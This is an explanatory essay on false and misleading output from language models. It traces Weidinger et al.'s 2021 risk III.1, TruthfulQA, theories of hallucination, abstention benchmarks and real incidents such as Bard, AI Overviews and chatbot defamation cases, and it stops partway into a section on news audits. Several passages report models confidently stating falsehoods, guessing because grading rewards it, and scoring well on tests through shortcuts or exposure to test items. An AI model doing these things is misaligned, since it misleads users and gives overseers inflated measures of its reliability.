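# False and misleading information from language models: Weidinger et al.'s risk III.1 and the evidence since

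## What the 2021 taxonomy says about false information

A language model is a computer system that learns to predict text. From a very large collection of writing, much of it taken from the web, it learns to give each possible next word a probability in the light of the words before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of a whole passage:

p(w) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

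Here w₁ to w_T are the words of the passage in order. Training adjusts the model until it assigns a high probability to passages like those in the collection, and software then produces an answer by drawing likely words one after another. Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. A model trained on the true sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may give a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat", which resembles them but may be false.

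Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. Disinformation is false information that someone creates to mislead. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact, such as an invented court case. Over-reliance means accepting a model's wrong answer when the user could have checked it.

Twenty-three researchers at DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) in December 2021. It describes 21 possible harms from language models in six areas: discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; information hazards, such as leaks of private data; misinformation harms; malicious uses; human-computer interaction harms; and automation, access and environmental harms. The researchers worked on it from autumn 2020 to summer 2021, more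 than a year before the release of ChatGPT, and took many of their examples from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The paper leaves out the benefits of language models, the harms of training them, and any risk that depended on abilities still several years away. A shorter version, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), appeared in June 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

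"III.1" is shorthand for the first risk in the third area, which the authors head "Disseminating false or misleading information".

### From a false answer to public distrust

Weidinger et al. illustrate III.1 with an imaginary exchange. A user asks how traffic rules differ between the UK and India, and the model replies that cars drive on the left in India and on the right in the UK. Both countries drive on the left, so the answer is right about India and wrong about the UK. A user who knows only India's rules would find that the part they could check was correct.

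Harm begins when a user believes false information. Weidinger and colleagues call this "deception", a word that normally implies intent, but they apply it whenever a model's output causes a false belief. They think this threatens personal autonomy and possibly safety, for instance when people come to overestimate what the model can do. A false answer may also make users surer of an opinion they already held without good grounds, and Weidinger and colleagues expect this to increase polarisation.

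In the last step, many misinformed people and a steady supply of misinformation may together amplify distrust across society and weaken what Weidinger et al. call its "shared epistemology", the common ground on which people settle what is true. They describe this as a threat to "epistemic security" that could harm democratic decision-making, among other things.

The step from false belief to distrust is the least explained part of the chain. Someone who believes a false answer and never finds out has no new reason for distrust. Distrust grows only if users discover the error, hear that others were misled, or meet so many conflicting accounts that checking seems pointless. Weidinger et al. do not specify which of these they expect. The omission matters for testing the claim because the two harms can move in opposite directions. A model whose errors are hard to notice would leave users with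 more false beliefs and, at least for a time, less distrust.

In a footnote, Weidinger et al. exclude nonsensical output from this category because gibberish is unlikely to make anyone believe something false, although their overview table still lists "nonsensical" information among the sources of misinformation harm. They include, as a special case, a model presenting a majority view as fact. A model favours the accounts that are prominent in its training text. Other accounts of the same event may be correct but scarce there because they were passed on by word of mouth, written in a less common language or censored. The harm in this case falls on minorities whose history or opinions the model treats as wrong.

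### Neighbouring risks, and a hard case

Area III contains two more risks. III.2 is material harm from false or poor information, with medicine and law as the main examples. In the sample exchange, a user reports a sudden headache, faintness, nausea and double vision, and the model suggests a hangover, although these are symptoms of an aneurysm. III.3 is leading users to unethical or illegal acts. In its example, the model cites an invented study in which "physical escalation" helps quarrelling couples in 65% of cases, which would now be called a hallucination.

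Intent separates area III from the disinformation risk in area IV, where a person asks the model for a falsehood in order to mislead others. The resulting text could be identical to an unintentional error. Area V covers why people trust a system. Users may credit a conversational agent with human competence because it sounds human, for example when a chatbot tells an anxious user that it is a qualified therapist.

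These categories overlap. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord may keep her deposit. The chatbot confidently and wrongly says yes, and she gives up £1,200 that she is legally owed. Her false belief falls under III.1 and her loss under III.2, where Weidinger and colleagues mention financial loss from false legal advice. If the chatbot had wrongly told her that she could change the locks, and she had broken the law by doing so, the case would seem to fit III.3 best, though III.2 also covers users who unwillingly commit a crime. (The 2022 version merged III.3 into III.2.) If the landlord had set up the chatbot to mislead tenants, the case would move to area IV, and if the tenant believed the answer because the chatbot introduced itself as a lawyer, area V would also apply.

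Each category describes one aspect of an event, so an event can fall under several categories. The traffic example also appears under III.2, as the cause of a possible road accident. A researcher who counts incidents under III.1 must therefore decide whether to include every false answer that somebody believed, or only those that did no further damage. Including every such answer fits the 2021 text better, since somebody believes the false information before nearly all the other harms in the area occur.

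### Is a more accurate model more dangerous?

Weidinger and colleagues suggest that a model that is right 99% of the time may be a greater hazard than one that is right 50% of the time, because people are more likely to rely heavily on the better model and will then face more serious consequences when it is wrong. They qualify the claim with "arguably" and offer no figures.

Let the measure be the number of falsehoods that users come to believe for every 1,000 answers:

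believed falsehoods = 1,000 × (1 − accuracy) × share of false answers accepted

| Accuracy | False answers per 1,000 | Share accepted (illustrative) | Believed falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50% | 500 | 1% | 5 |
| 50% | 500 | 1.8% | 9 |
| 50% | 500 | 10% | 50 |

The acceptance figures are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. If users accept 90% of the better model's errors and 1% of the worse model's, the better model does cause more false beliefs, nine per 1,000 answers against five. But the worse model makes fifty times as many errors, so this reversal requires users to accept the better model's errors at more than fifty times the rate. If users accept even 2% of the worse model's errors, they believe ten falsehoods per 1,000 answers, as many as the better model would cause if they accepted every error it made. It is hard to imagine people using a system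 for information while rejecting more than 98% of its errors.

Much of the difficulty comes from the two numbers in the paper's example. The required rise in acceptance equals the ratio of the two error rates, which is modest for smaller improvements. If accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, acceptance only has to double, say from 40% to a little over 80%. The argument is therefore much stronger as a warning about gradual improvement than in its original form.

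The argument is also stronger if we consider total harm rather than the number of errors accepted per answer, and Weidinger et al.'s phrase "more serious consequences" suggests that they mean total harm. Total harm also depends on how often people use the model and how much harm each accepted error does. Suppose that people accept three times as large a share of the better model's false answers, ask it five times as many questions, and suffer four times as much harm from each error they accept. Together, these factors increase harm sixtyfold, which outweighs the fiftyfold difference in error rates. These figures are hypothetical too, but the direction of each is plausible. People soon stop consulting a source that is wrong half the time, and they are unlikely to ask it about a drug dose or a contract. A good model's few remaining errors may also be harder to spot.

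But this calculation omits the benefits of correct answers. Per 1,000 answers, the better model gives 990 correct ones and the weaker model 500. Weidinger and colleagues state that they do not weigh benefits against risks, so a model can pose a greater hazard in their sense even if it leaves the public much better informed.

The main text of the 2022 version omits the comparison, the UK and India exchange, and the phrase "epistemic security". Its introduction makes the milder point that as output improves on some tasks, users may give more credence to misinformation on others. This claim doesn't depend on a fiftyfold change, only on people extending their trust from subjects where the model is reliable to subjects where it is not.

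### What the authors could show in 2021

Weidinger and colleagues label each of their 21 risks either "observed" or "anticipated", and they label III.1 "observed". The evidence for that label concerns what models produce, and it left little doubt that they produce false information. They cite several tests in which GPT-3 and Gopher, DeepMind's own model, gave false answers, including one built on common misconceptions in which larger models did worse. They also report that GPT-3 tended to name frequently mentioned places such as "America" when the correct answer was a rarely mentioned one, such as the Namibian town of Keetmanshoop.

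Under III.1, the taxonomy cites no experiment testing whether users believed a model's unintended errors. The closest evidence appears under malicious uses, where expert cybersecurity analysts mistook fake threat reports from GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, for real ones. Fluent false text could evidently fool specialists, but researchers had generated those reports for that purpose. On over-reliance, the taxonomy cites a 2012 study by Kim and Sundar, which found that people gave more credibility to information from chatbots that seemed more human. It labels over-reliance itself "anticipated", meaning not yet confirmed. This is somewhat awkward, because false answers mislead only people who accept them, and over-reliance is a main route to undue acceptance. The evidence for III.2 also involves no real users. The taxonomy classes that risk as observed because a GPT-3 chatbot encouraged a fictitious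 patient to commit suicide in a trial by medical practitioners.

The later steps were conjecture. The sentence on polarisation has no citation. For distrust, Weidinger et al. cite research on other technologies, including work by Ognyanova and colleagues (2020) on misinformation and declining trust in mainstream media, and reason that the same problems may recur if language models replace or supplement those technologies. This argument by analogy was reasonable at a time when no chatbot built on such a model was yet in mass use. The 2022 version defines "observed" as meaning that a risk has "already been evidenced" in language models, a description that fits the false answers well but hardly applies to the social consequences.

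### How the category has changed

Google DeepMind revised the scheme in October 2023 in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, which keeps misinformation harms as one of six areas and extends it to images, audio and video. III.1 becomes three entries: false beliefs, erosion of trust in public information, and pollution of the information ecosystem, as when synthetic or inaccurate material fills a shared resource like Wikipedia. Medical and legal harm no longer has its own entry in this area. Over-reliance moves to a group of harms to human autonomy, where it has the broader meaning of emotional or material dependence on a model. The example is loss of skills.

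The separate entry for trust partly fills the gap in the 2021 chain. Its example is a court where people dismiss genuine recordings as synthetic. This kind of distrust can arise even if no one has believed a model's false answer, because people only need to know that convincing fakes exist.

The 2023 paper also uses misinformation to explain why testing a model alone is insufficient. Capability tests can measure how often the model produces factual errors. Whether those errors mislead people depends on who uses the system and in what setting, so it has to be studied through human interaction. Effects on public knowledge or trust require study of the wider society. These three layers correspond closely to the steps of III.1. The paper's review of existing safety evaluations, up to 10 October 2023, found that studies at the second and third layers were rare and that most evaluations examined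 capability, for which the evidence was already good in 2021.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, also from Google DeepMind and published in April 2024, has a separate chapter on misinformation. The chapter keeps the distinction between misinformation and disinformation but discusses them together, and covers how widely used assistants might affect the spread of falsehoods and political propaganda.

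Outside the company, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) still defines misinformation harms almost exactly as Weidinger's group did in 2021. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, so a false answer and a general loss of trust would naturally fall into different categories. Slattery and colleagues use seven areas. *Brainrot* (2026) describes their scheme as an expansion of the "seminal" taxonomy by Weidinger's group, and lists that taxonomy's six areas under their 2022 names.

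Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 about the 24 risks in that scheme. Its "False or misleading information" category roughly combines III.1 and III.2. It covers systems that inadvertently produce or spread falsehoods, and the physical, emotional or material harm that results when people act on them. The category ranked fifth for expected severity over the next five years, scoring 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 5, only 0.05 below the highest score. Disinformation, over-reliance and the loss of a "consensus reality" are separate entries. Over-reliance ranked twentieth for severity, which is surprising because much of the damage from false answers depends on it. However, the experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise, so part of the gap may reflect who rated each risk.

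## Why models state falsehoods, and what reduces them

Language models state some falsehoods because their training text contains them. Weidinger and colleagues observe that web text includes misinformation and disinformation, along with novels, poems and jokes not meant as statements of fact. "Dragons live behind this mountain range" is harmless in a story, but the models of 2021 did not reliably keep such material out of factual answers.

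A model trained only on true sentences can still recombine them into a false one, as in the example of Leila and the cat. A true sentence and a false one can also have nearly the same wording, such as "birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly." Weidinger et al. cite a 2020 study by Kassner and Schütze in which two earlier models, ELMo and BERT, did not reliably tell such pairs apart.

Whether some sentences are true depends on the time, place or speaker. "Obama is president" was true in 2015 and false in 2018. Weidinger and colleagues argue that training text does not capture this context, and that this arguably sets a theoretical limit on what a model can learn. This part of their account has held up least well, because software can now put the date, the user's location or a newly retrieved document into a model's input. That supplies much of the missing context, though a model may still misread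 it.

They concluded that larger models would be "insufficient for fully resolving" the problem. The main experiment behind that prediction was a test called TruthfulQA.

### TruthfulQA and imitative falsehoods

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*, which cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. Some people get each question wrong because of a common misconception, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. They tested an initial batch on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model.

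An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" is truthful. Because a model could get a perfect score by never answering, human judges also rated whether each answer was informative.

| | Truthful | Truthful and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participant | 94% | 87% | 6% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, "helpful" prompt | 58% | 21% | 42% |
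| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, default prompt | 20% | 18% | 79% |
| GPT-Neo/J, 6 billion parameters | 27% | 18% | 72% |
| GPT-Neo/J, 125 million parameters | 44% | 10% | 44% |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. The best model was far behind the human baseline, which came from one person who answered 250 of the questions with internet access. Even the 58% overstates how well the model did. The "helpful" prompt instructed GPT-3 to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. The share of truthful answers almost tripled, almost entirely because the model declined to answer more often, while the share that were both truthful and informative rose by only about three percentage points.

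Lin and colleagues also found that larger models were generally less truthful, which they call inverse scaling. In the GPT-Neo/J family, a set of open models similar to GPT-3, the largest model has 48 times as many parameters as the smallest and was 17 percentage points less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

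As the mirror example suggests, small models scored as truthful partly because some of their answers said nothing useful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model gave more answers that were both true and informative than the smallest did, but also many more false ones. Evasion can't explain the whole trend, though, because the larger model still did 12% worse on a multiple-choice version, where a model cannot score by being vague.

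Lin et al. explain the pattern by imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because they are likely under its training text. A larger model fits that text better, so it should reproduce popular errors more faithfully. Alternatively, the questions may have confused large models for some other reason, such as odd phrasing. This was a serious possibility because Lin et al. had selected more than half of the questions because GPT-3 did not answer them reliably.

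To separate the two, they changed one to three words in each question, keeping its form but removing the misconception. GPT-3 wrongly said that fortune cookies originated in China, but correctly said that chocolate chip cookies originated in the United States. Every model family improved with size on these matched controls, so the form of the questions did not cause the larger models' failures on the originals. The researchers then paraphrased the original questions. Scores barely changed, and GPT-3 still said that the other lemmings would follow the first one off the cliff.

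The selection of questions doesn't explain the trend either. GPT-Neo/J wasn't used to select the questions and showed the same decline. On the 380 unfiltered questions, the average truth score fell from 0.378 for the smallest GPT-3 model to 0.284 for the largest.

These results make imitation the best explanation for most of the errors, but the evidence is indirect because nobody measured how probable each false answer was in the training text. Lin and colleagues also concede that they could not rule out weaknesses related to a question's meaning rather than its wording. For instance, a model might answer questions about superstitions badly without having learned the particular superstition.

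### What happened to inverse scaling

The trend did not hold for three newer model families, from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. In multiple-choice results reported in an appendix to the paper, scores rose with size among the largest models in each family. OpenAI had trained its InstructGPT models further on human preferences, and DeepMind had filtered Gopher's training text more heavily. Anthropic's model improved with size only after an extra training step that encouraged "helpful, honest, and harmless" answers. Without that step, its scores fell with size, as in the older models. Progress was slow, however, and a straight-line projection put an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters at only 48%, against 95% for a human, though Lin and colleagues expected faster improvement in practice.

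By January 2025, even base models, which have only learned to predict text, seemed to improve as they got larger (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*). Chat models still did substantially better than base models of similar general ability, which suggests that the difference comes from post-training, the later stage in which developers use human ratings and other feedback to shape a model's answers.

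It is unclear how much the scores mean, because *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Turner, 2025) showed that simple rules could find many of the correct answers in the widely used multiple-choice version without the question. One rule is to eliminate options that mean the same thing, since only one answer can be correct. For example, it rules out both "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana" as explanations of the song "Puff the Magic Dragon". Another is to pick the odd one out. Turner estimated from 256 questions that the two rules together could reach 79.6% accuracy, though this may be a slight overestimate. An automated version reached 66.6%. Random guessing gives 22.4%, and the best published score in November 2024 was 80.8%.

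Evans and colleagues responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer, similar in length and format where possible. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old version, and the team took this as a sign that models had not been exploiting the extra options. This is weak evidence, because the expected score from random guessing also rises, from about 22% to 50%. Their better evidence is that models performed very similarly on the two versions.

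The new version also has shortcuts. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a simple classifier from six surface features, including length, hedging and the number of negations. It picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing any questions. According to an online summary of the paper, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones, and the classifier's accuracy exceeds the scores of 16 of the 18 models on a public TruthfulQA leaderboard in September 2026. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on only the answer options, and it reached 83%.

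None of this proves that ordinary models use the shortcut. "No" is often the right reply to a misconception, and a model given the question need not rely on the shortcut to answer it. When Namjoo et al. removed the most lopsided pairs, the remaining 476 pairs ranked 14 open models in much the same order as the full set. TruthfulQA's rankings are therefore more trustworthy than its percentage scores.

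Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training text, is harder to exclude. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, and Evans and colleagues acknowledge that developers may use them or similar ones as a target in post-training. Turner lists a score of 95.5% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro after it was given 256 examples from the test. A high score today may show only that a model has learned to avoid the misconceptions in this test.

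Weidinger and colleagues' 2021 prediction holds as worded, since much larger models still state falsehoods. The prediction is compatible with scale helping. Base models appear to have become more truthful as they grew, but developers also changed the training text, so the improvement can't all be attributed to size.

### Rare facts and rewarded guesses

Models can learn misconceptions that their training text repeats, but many hallucinations arise because the text hardly contains the relevant facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explains such errors statistically. It describes a test from May 2025 in which researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all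 wrong.

Their argument starts from an easier task than writing, which is to sort plausible statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do this sorting if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. A model that rarely generated errors would therefore also be good at sorting. Where sorting is hard, generation must go wrong too:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

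|V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. Training keeps δ small as well, because a model with a large δ could predict its training text better simply by rescaling its probabilities.

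Birthdays are hard to sort because they follow no pattern. A model that has never met a person's birthday cannot work it out from other people's. To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's: the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier form of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and the 2025 version extends it to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

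error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of one-off facts, m the number of possible wrong answers and N the number of training examples. If s = 0.20, m = 364 and N is one billion, the two middle terms are about 0.005 each, so the error rate is at least 18.9% minus δ. If N is only one million, the last term before δ grows to about 0.12, which makes the bound much looser.

The theorem covers base models and assumes that the facts are random and independent. It does not imply that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Post-training could in principle move a model towards that behaviour, but Kalai et al. argue that it has not done so because of the tests that developers try to do well on. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer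 or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai et al. examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

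p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p exceeds t, so answering pays only above the threshold.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The paper prints the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. The arithmetic is otherwise sound, and it shows that ordinary grading rewards guessing. It is less clear how much of today's hallucination results from this, because Kalai and colleagues do not train a model under the new rule to see whether it guesses less.

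### Retrieval, citations and calibration

Retrieval means fetching documents when a question is asked and answering from them. It suits rare facts well, since a birthday that appears on one web page may be easy to find even if a model could not reliably memorise it. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 with a text-based web browser, did best among the newer models in the TruthfulQA appendix, but it remained well short of the human baseline.

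Retrieval is limited by its dependence on sources. A search about a popular myth may return pages that repeat it, and a model can misread an accurate page. Kalai et al. add that ordinary grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing conclusive. Searching also doesn't help with errors of reasoning. In ten trials in 2025, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek's R1 model, which writes out its reasoning before answering, counted correctly by spelling out the word.

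Citations let a user check an answer if the source exists and supports the claim. A reference written from memory is the kind of arbitrary fact that models tend to hallucinate. When asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation without a web search, three popular models each gave a different wrong title. Retrieval largely removes this failure because the software can link to a page it has fetched, though that page may not support the sentence that cites it.

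Developers can use a second program to check a model's answers against their sources, but some tests of these programs are badly flawed. One of them, HaluBench, takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test cases from an older collection in which hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and accurate ones average 2.3. Namjoo and colleagues ran their six-feature classifier on those cases without showing it the question or the retrieved text. Given one hallucinated and one accurate answer, it would pick out the hallucinated one about 97% of the time. A checking program could therefore score very well on these cases by measuring answer length.

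A model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Base models are often well calibrated. OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Post-training can therefore make a model's confidence less informative even when it corrects misconceptions.

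Calibration doesn't remove errors either. A model that gave every possible birthday a probability of 1/365 would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Calibration helps the user, or the software, identify which answers to doubt. Kalai et al. propose testing it through the model's behaviour, by setting several confidence thresholds and checking at each one whether the model answers only when its chance of being right exceeds that threshold. They leave open whether existing models would pass.

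### Abstention and the models of late 2026

Developers can also train a model to abstain when it is unsure, but it will then withhold some answers that would have been right. The best current evidence on this trade-off comes from *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall in areas such as law, health, business and software engineering. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed it for the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. This is the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with t set at 0.5.

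When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 a year later, even though the test's makers had removed questions that had become too easy. Contamination is unlikely to explain the rise, because scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

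The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly. It is the share of those that the model answered wrongly instead of declining or answering in part. In Artificial Analysis's results from October and November 2026, it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon. Astra's share of wrong answers across all questions was lower than 59%. If it answered 65% of the questions correctly, a figure chosen for illustration, it would have been wrong on 59% of the other 35%, or about 21 questions in every 100.

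A model can have a low rate without knowing much, since one that declined every question would score 0%. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

Companies' own figures come from other methods, so they can't be compared with these. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI lowered the hallucination rate in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, from 4.2% to 2% on launch day, and the rate for that model's predecessor from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described the changes as fixes to give its best estimate of performance.

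The main score and the hallucination rate together give the overall results for two of the four models. Out of 100 questions, Claude Opus 5.5 answered about 65 correctly and 17 wrongly, while Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59 correctly and 5 wrongly. Each declined the rest or answered them only in part. Opus's full answers were right about 79% of the time, compared with 93% for Carbon's.

Opus answers more questions, and gives about seven more correct answers and about 13 more false ones per 100 questions. Under the scoring rule, it scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a correct one, which corresponds to a threshold of roughly 35%. Such a threshold could suit someone looking for a lead to check, but hardly someone asking about a drug dose.

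## What deployed products have told the public

Most people encounter language models through products such as chatbots, search pages and phone news alerts. The product's developer decides which documents the model receives, how short its answer must be and whether anyone checks it. Each of these decisions can lead to errors.

### How the errors arose

Some false answers are ordinary hallucinations that nobody caught. In February 2023 Google announced its chatbot Bard with an advertisement in which a user asked which James Webb Space Telescope discoveries to share with a nine-year-old. Bard answered that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system, but the Very Large Telescope in Chile had taken one in 2004. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on the day Reuters reported the mistake.

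Other errors start with a bad source. Google's AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes from web pages and that appear above search results. Soon after their US launch in May 2024, one included advice to mix glue into pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. The advice came from a joke posted on Reddit eleven years earlier. People can also plant false material. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists, citing a championship he had invented. A day later, Google also ranked him first, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

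A model can also distort an accurate source. When someone asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was inducted into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the AI Overview linked to the organisation's website, which lists him, but answered that there was no record of his induction. Apple's phones made the same kind of error when condensing several news alerts into one line, which appeared under the publisher's name. In December 2024, a summary of BBC alerts falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors had charged with murdering the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. In January 2025, another named Luke Littler as world darts champion before he had played the final. The BBC complained, and Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps that month.

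In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument in February 2024. It found that the airline had negligently misrepresented its policy and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. The conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may not have used a language model, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply equally to one that did.

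### AI Overviews in 2026

Google's search engine has 2.5 billion monthly users, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of AI Overviews on medical questions. At The New York Times's request, the start-up Oumi measured how often these summaries are right. It ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of short factual questions, in October 2025 and again in February 2026, and marked the answers with its own AI system. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91% after Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3.

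Over the same period, among correct answers, the share whose linked pages did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. Together, these figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%, even though more answers were correct.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. The second objection is fair, and it undermines the article's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That estimate applies the error rate on SimpleQA to all of Google's five trillion searches a year, although many searches produce no AI Overview and few resemble a SimpleQA question. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that Oumi's test also does not show whether users would have done better with ordinary search results.

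In *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), researchers at Washington University in St. Louis counted individual claims instead of whole answers and reported that the cited sources failed to support nearly one in nine. This figure measures only whether the sources support the claims, and most of the unsupported claims may well be true. Only a small fraction of the unsupported cases involved fabrication, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

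### False statements about real people

Some hallucinations harm the person they describe as well as misleading the reader. In 2023 ChatGPT told users that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he had actually reported the bribes. His lawyers threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation, but he never filed the suit.

That spring the law professor Eugene Volokh asked ChatGPT for examples of sexual harassment by legal academics. It named Jonathan Turley of George Washington University and cited a Washington Post article about a class trip to Alaska. The article, the trip and the accusation were all made up. Turley wrote a newspaper column about this, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot then repeated the accusation and cited his column, which made the false claim look better supported because the source was real.

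Mark Walters, an American radio host, did go to court. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it wrongly described Walters as a man accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for several reasons:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the link, OpenAI's notices warned of errors, and Riehl soon established that the story was untrue.
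- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. As a public figure he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, and he had no evidence of it.
- He had suffered no damage for which he could recover money.

Much of this reasoning depended on the scepticism of a single reader. If an employer had believed the same answer and turned Walters down for a job, the first and last reasons would have been considerably weaker.

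European data protection law requires companies to keep personal data accurate, whether or not an error damages someone's reputation. In March 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, invoked this rule in a complaint to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. He had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. The false story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. noyb argues that a general disclaimer cannot excuse such an answer, and it asks for an order and a fine. The complaint does not itself establish a breach.

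In the United States, the activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google for defamation. He alleges that Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault against him, linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and offered arguments for his execution. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case on July 24, 2026. At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. Adams did not find Google liable. She relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new legal questions undecided.

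One of those questions is whether Google acted with actual malice. Starbuck claims that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model, and says he learned this from the chatbot. Adams called the theory "sensational" but declined to reject it before the two sides had exchanged evidence. A chatbot's account of its own design is weak evidence, since it may be another hallucination.

A German court held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). Google was contesting the decision in June 2026, so it may not stand. Forrester's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (2026) reports that by late October two German courts were treating AI answers as the platform's own speech. This removes search engines' long-standing defence that they only point to what others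 have published.

### Audits of answers about the news

Incidents and lawsuits show what can go wrong but not how often. Auditors measure how often by choosing a set of questions, collecting the answers and marking them.

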